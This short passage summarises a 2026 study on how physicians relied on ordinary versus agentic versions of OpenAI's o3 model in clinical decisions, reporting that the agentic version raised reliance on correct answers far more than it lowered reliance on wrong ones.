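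One experiment suggests that the way a language model works can change how readily physicians accept its answers. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared physicians' reliance on two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, an ordinary one and an agentic one, which can take steps such as looking things up before it answers. Physicians gave a correct answer less than their highest level of reliance in 37 cases with the ordinary version, but in only five with the agentic version. The number of wrong answers they relied on most highly fell much less, from 67 to 49.
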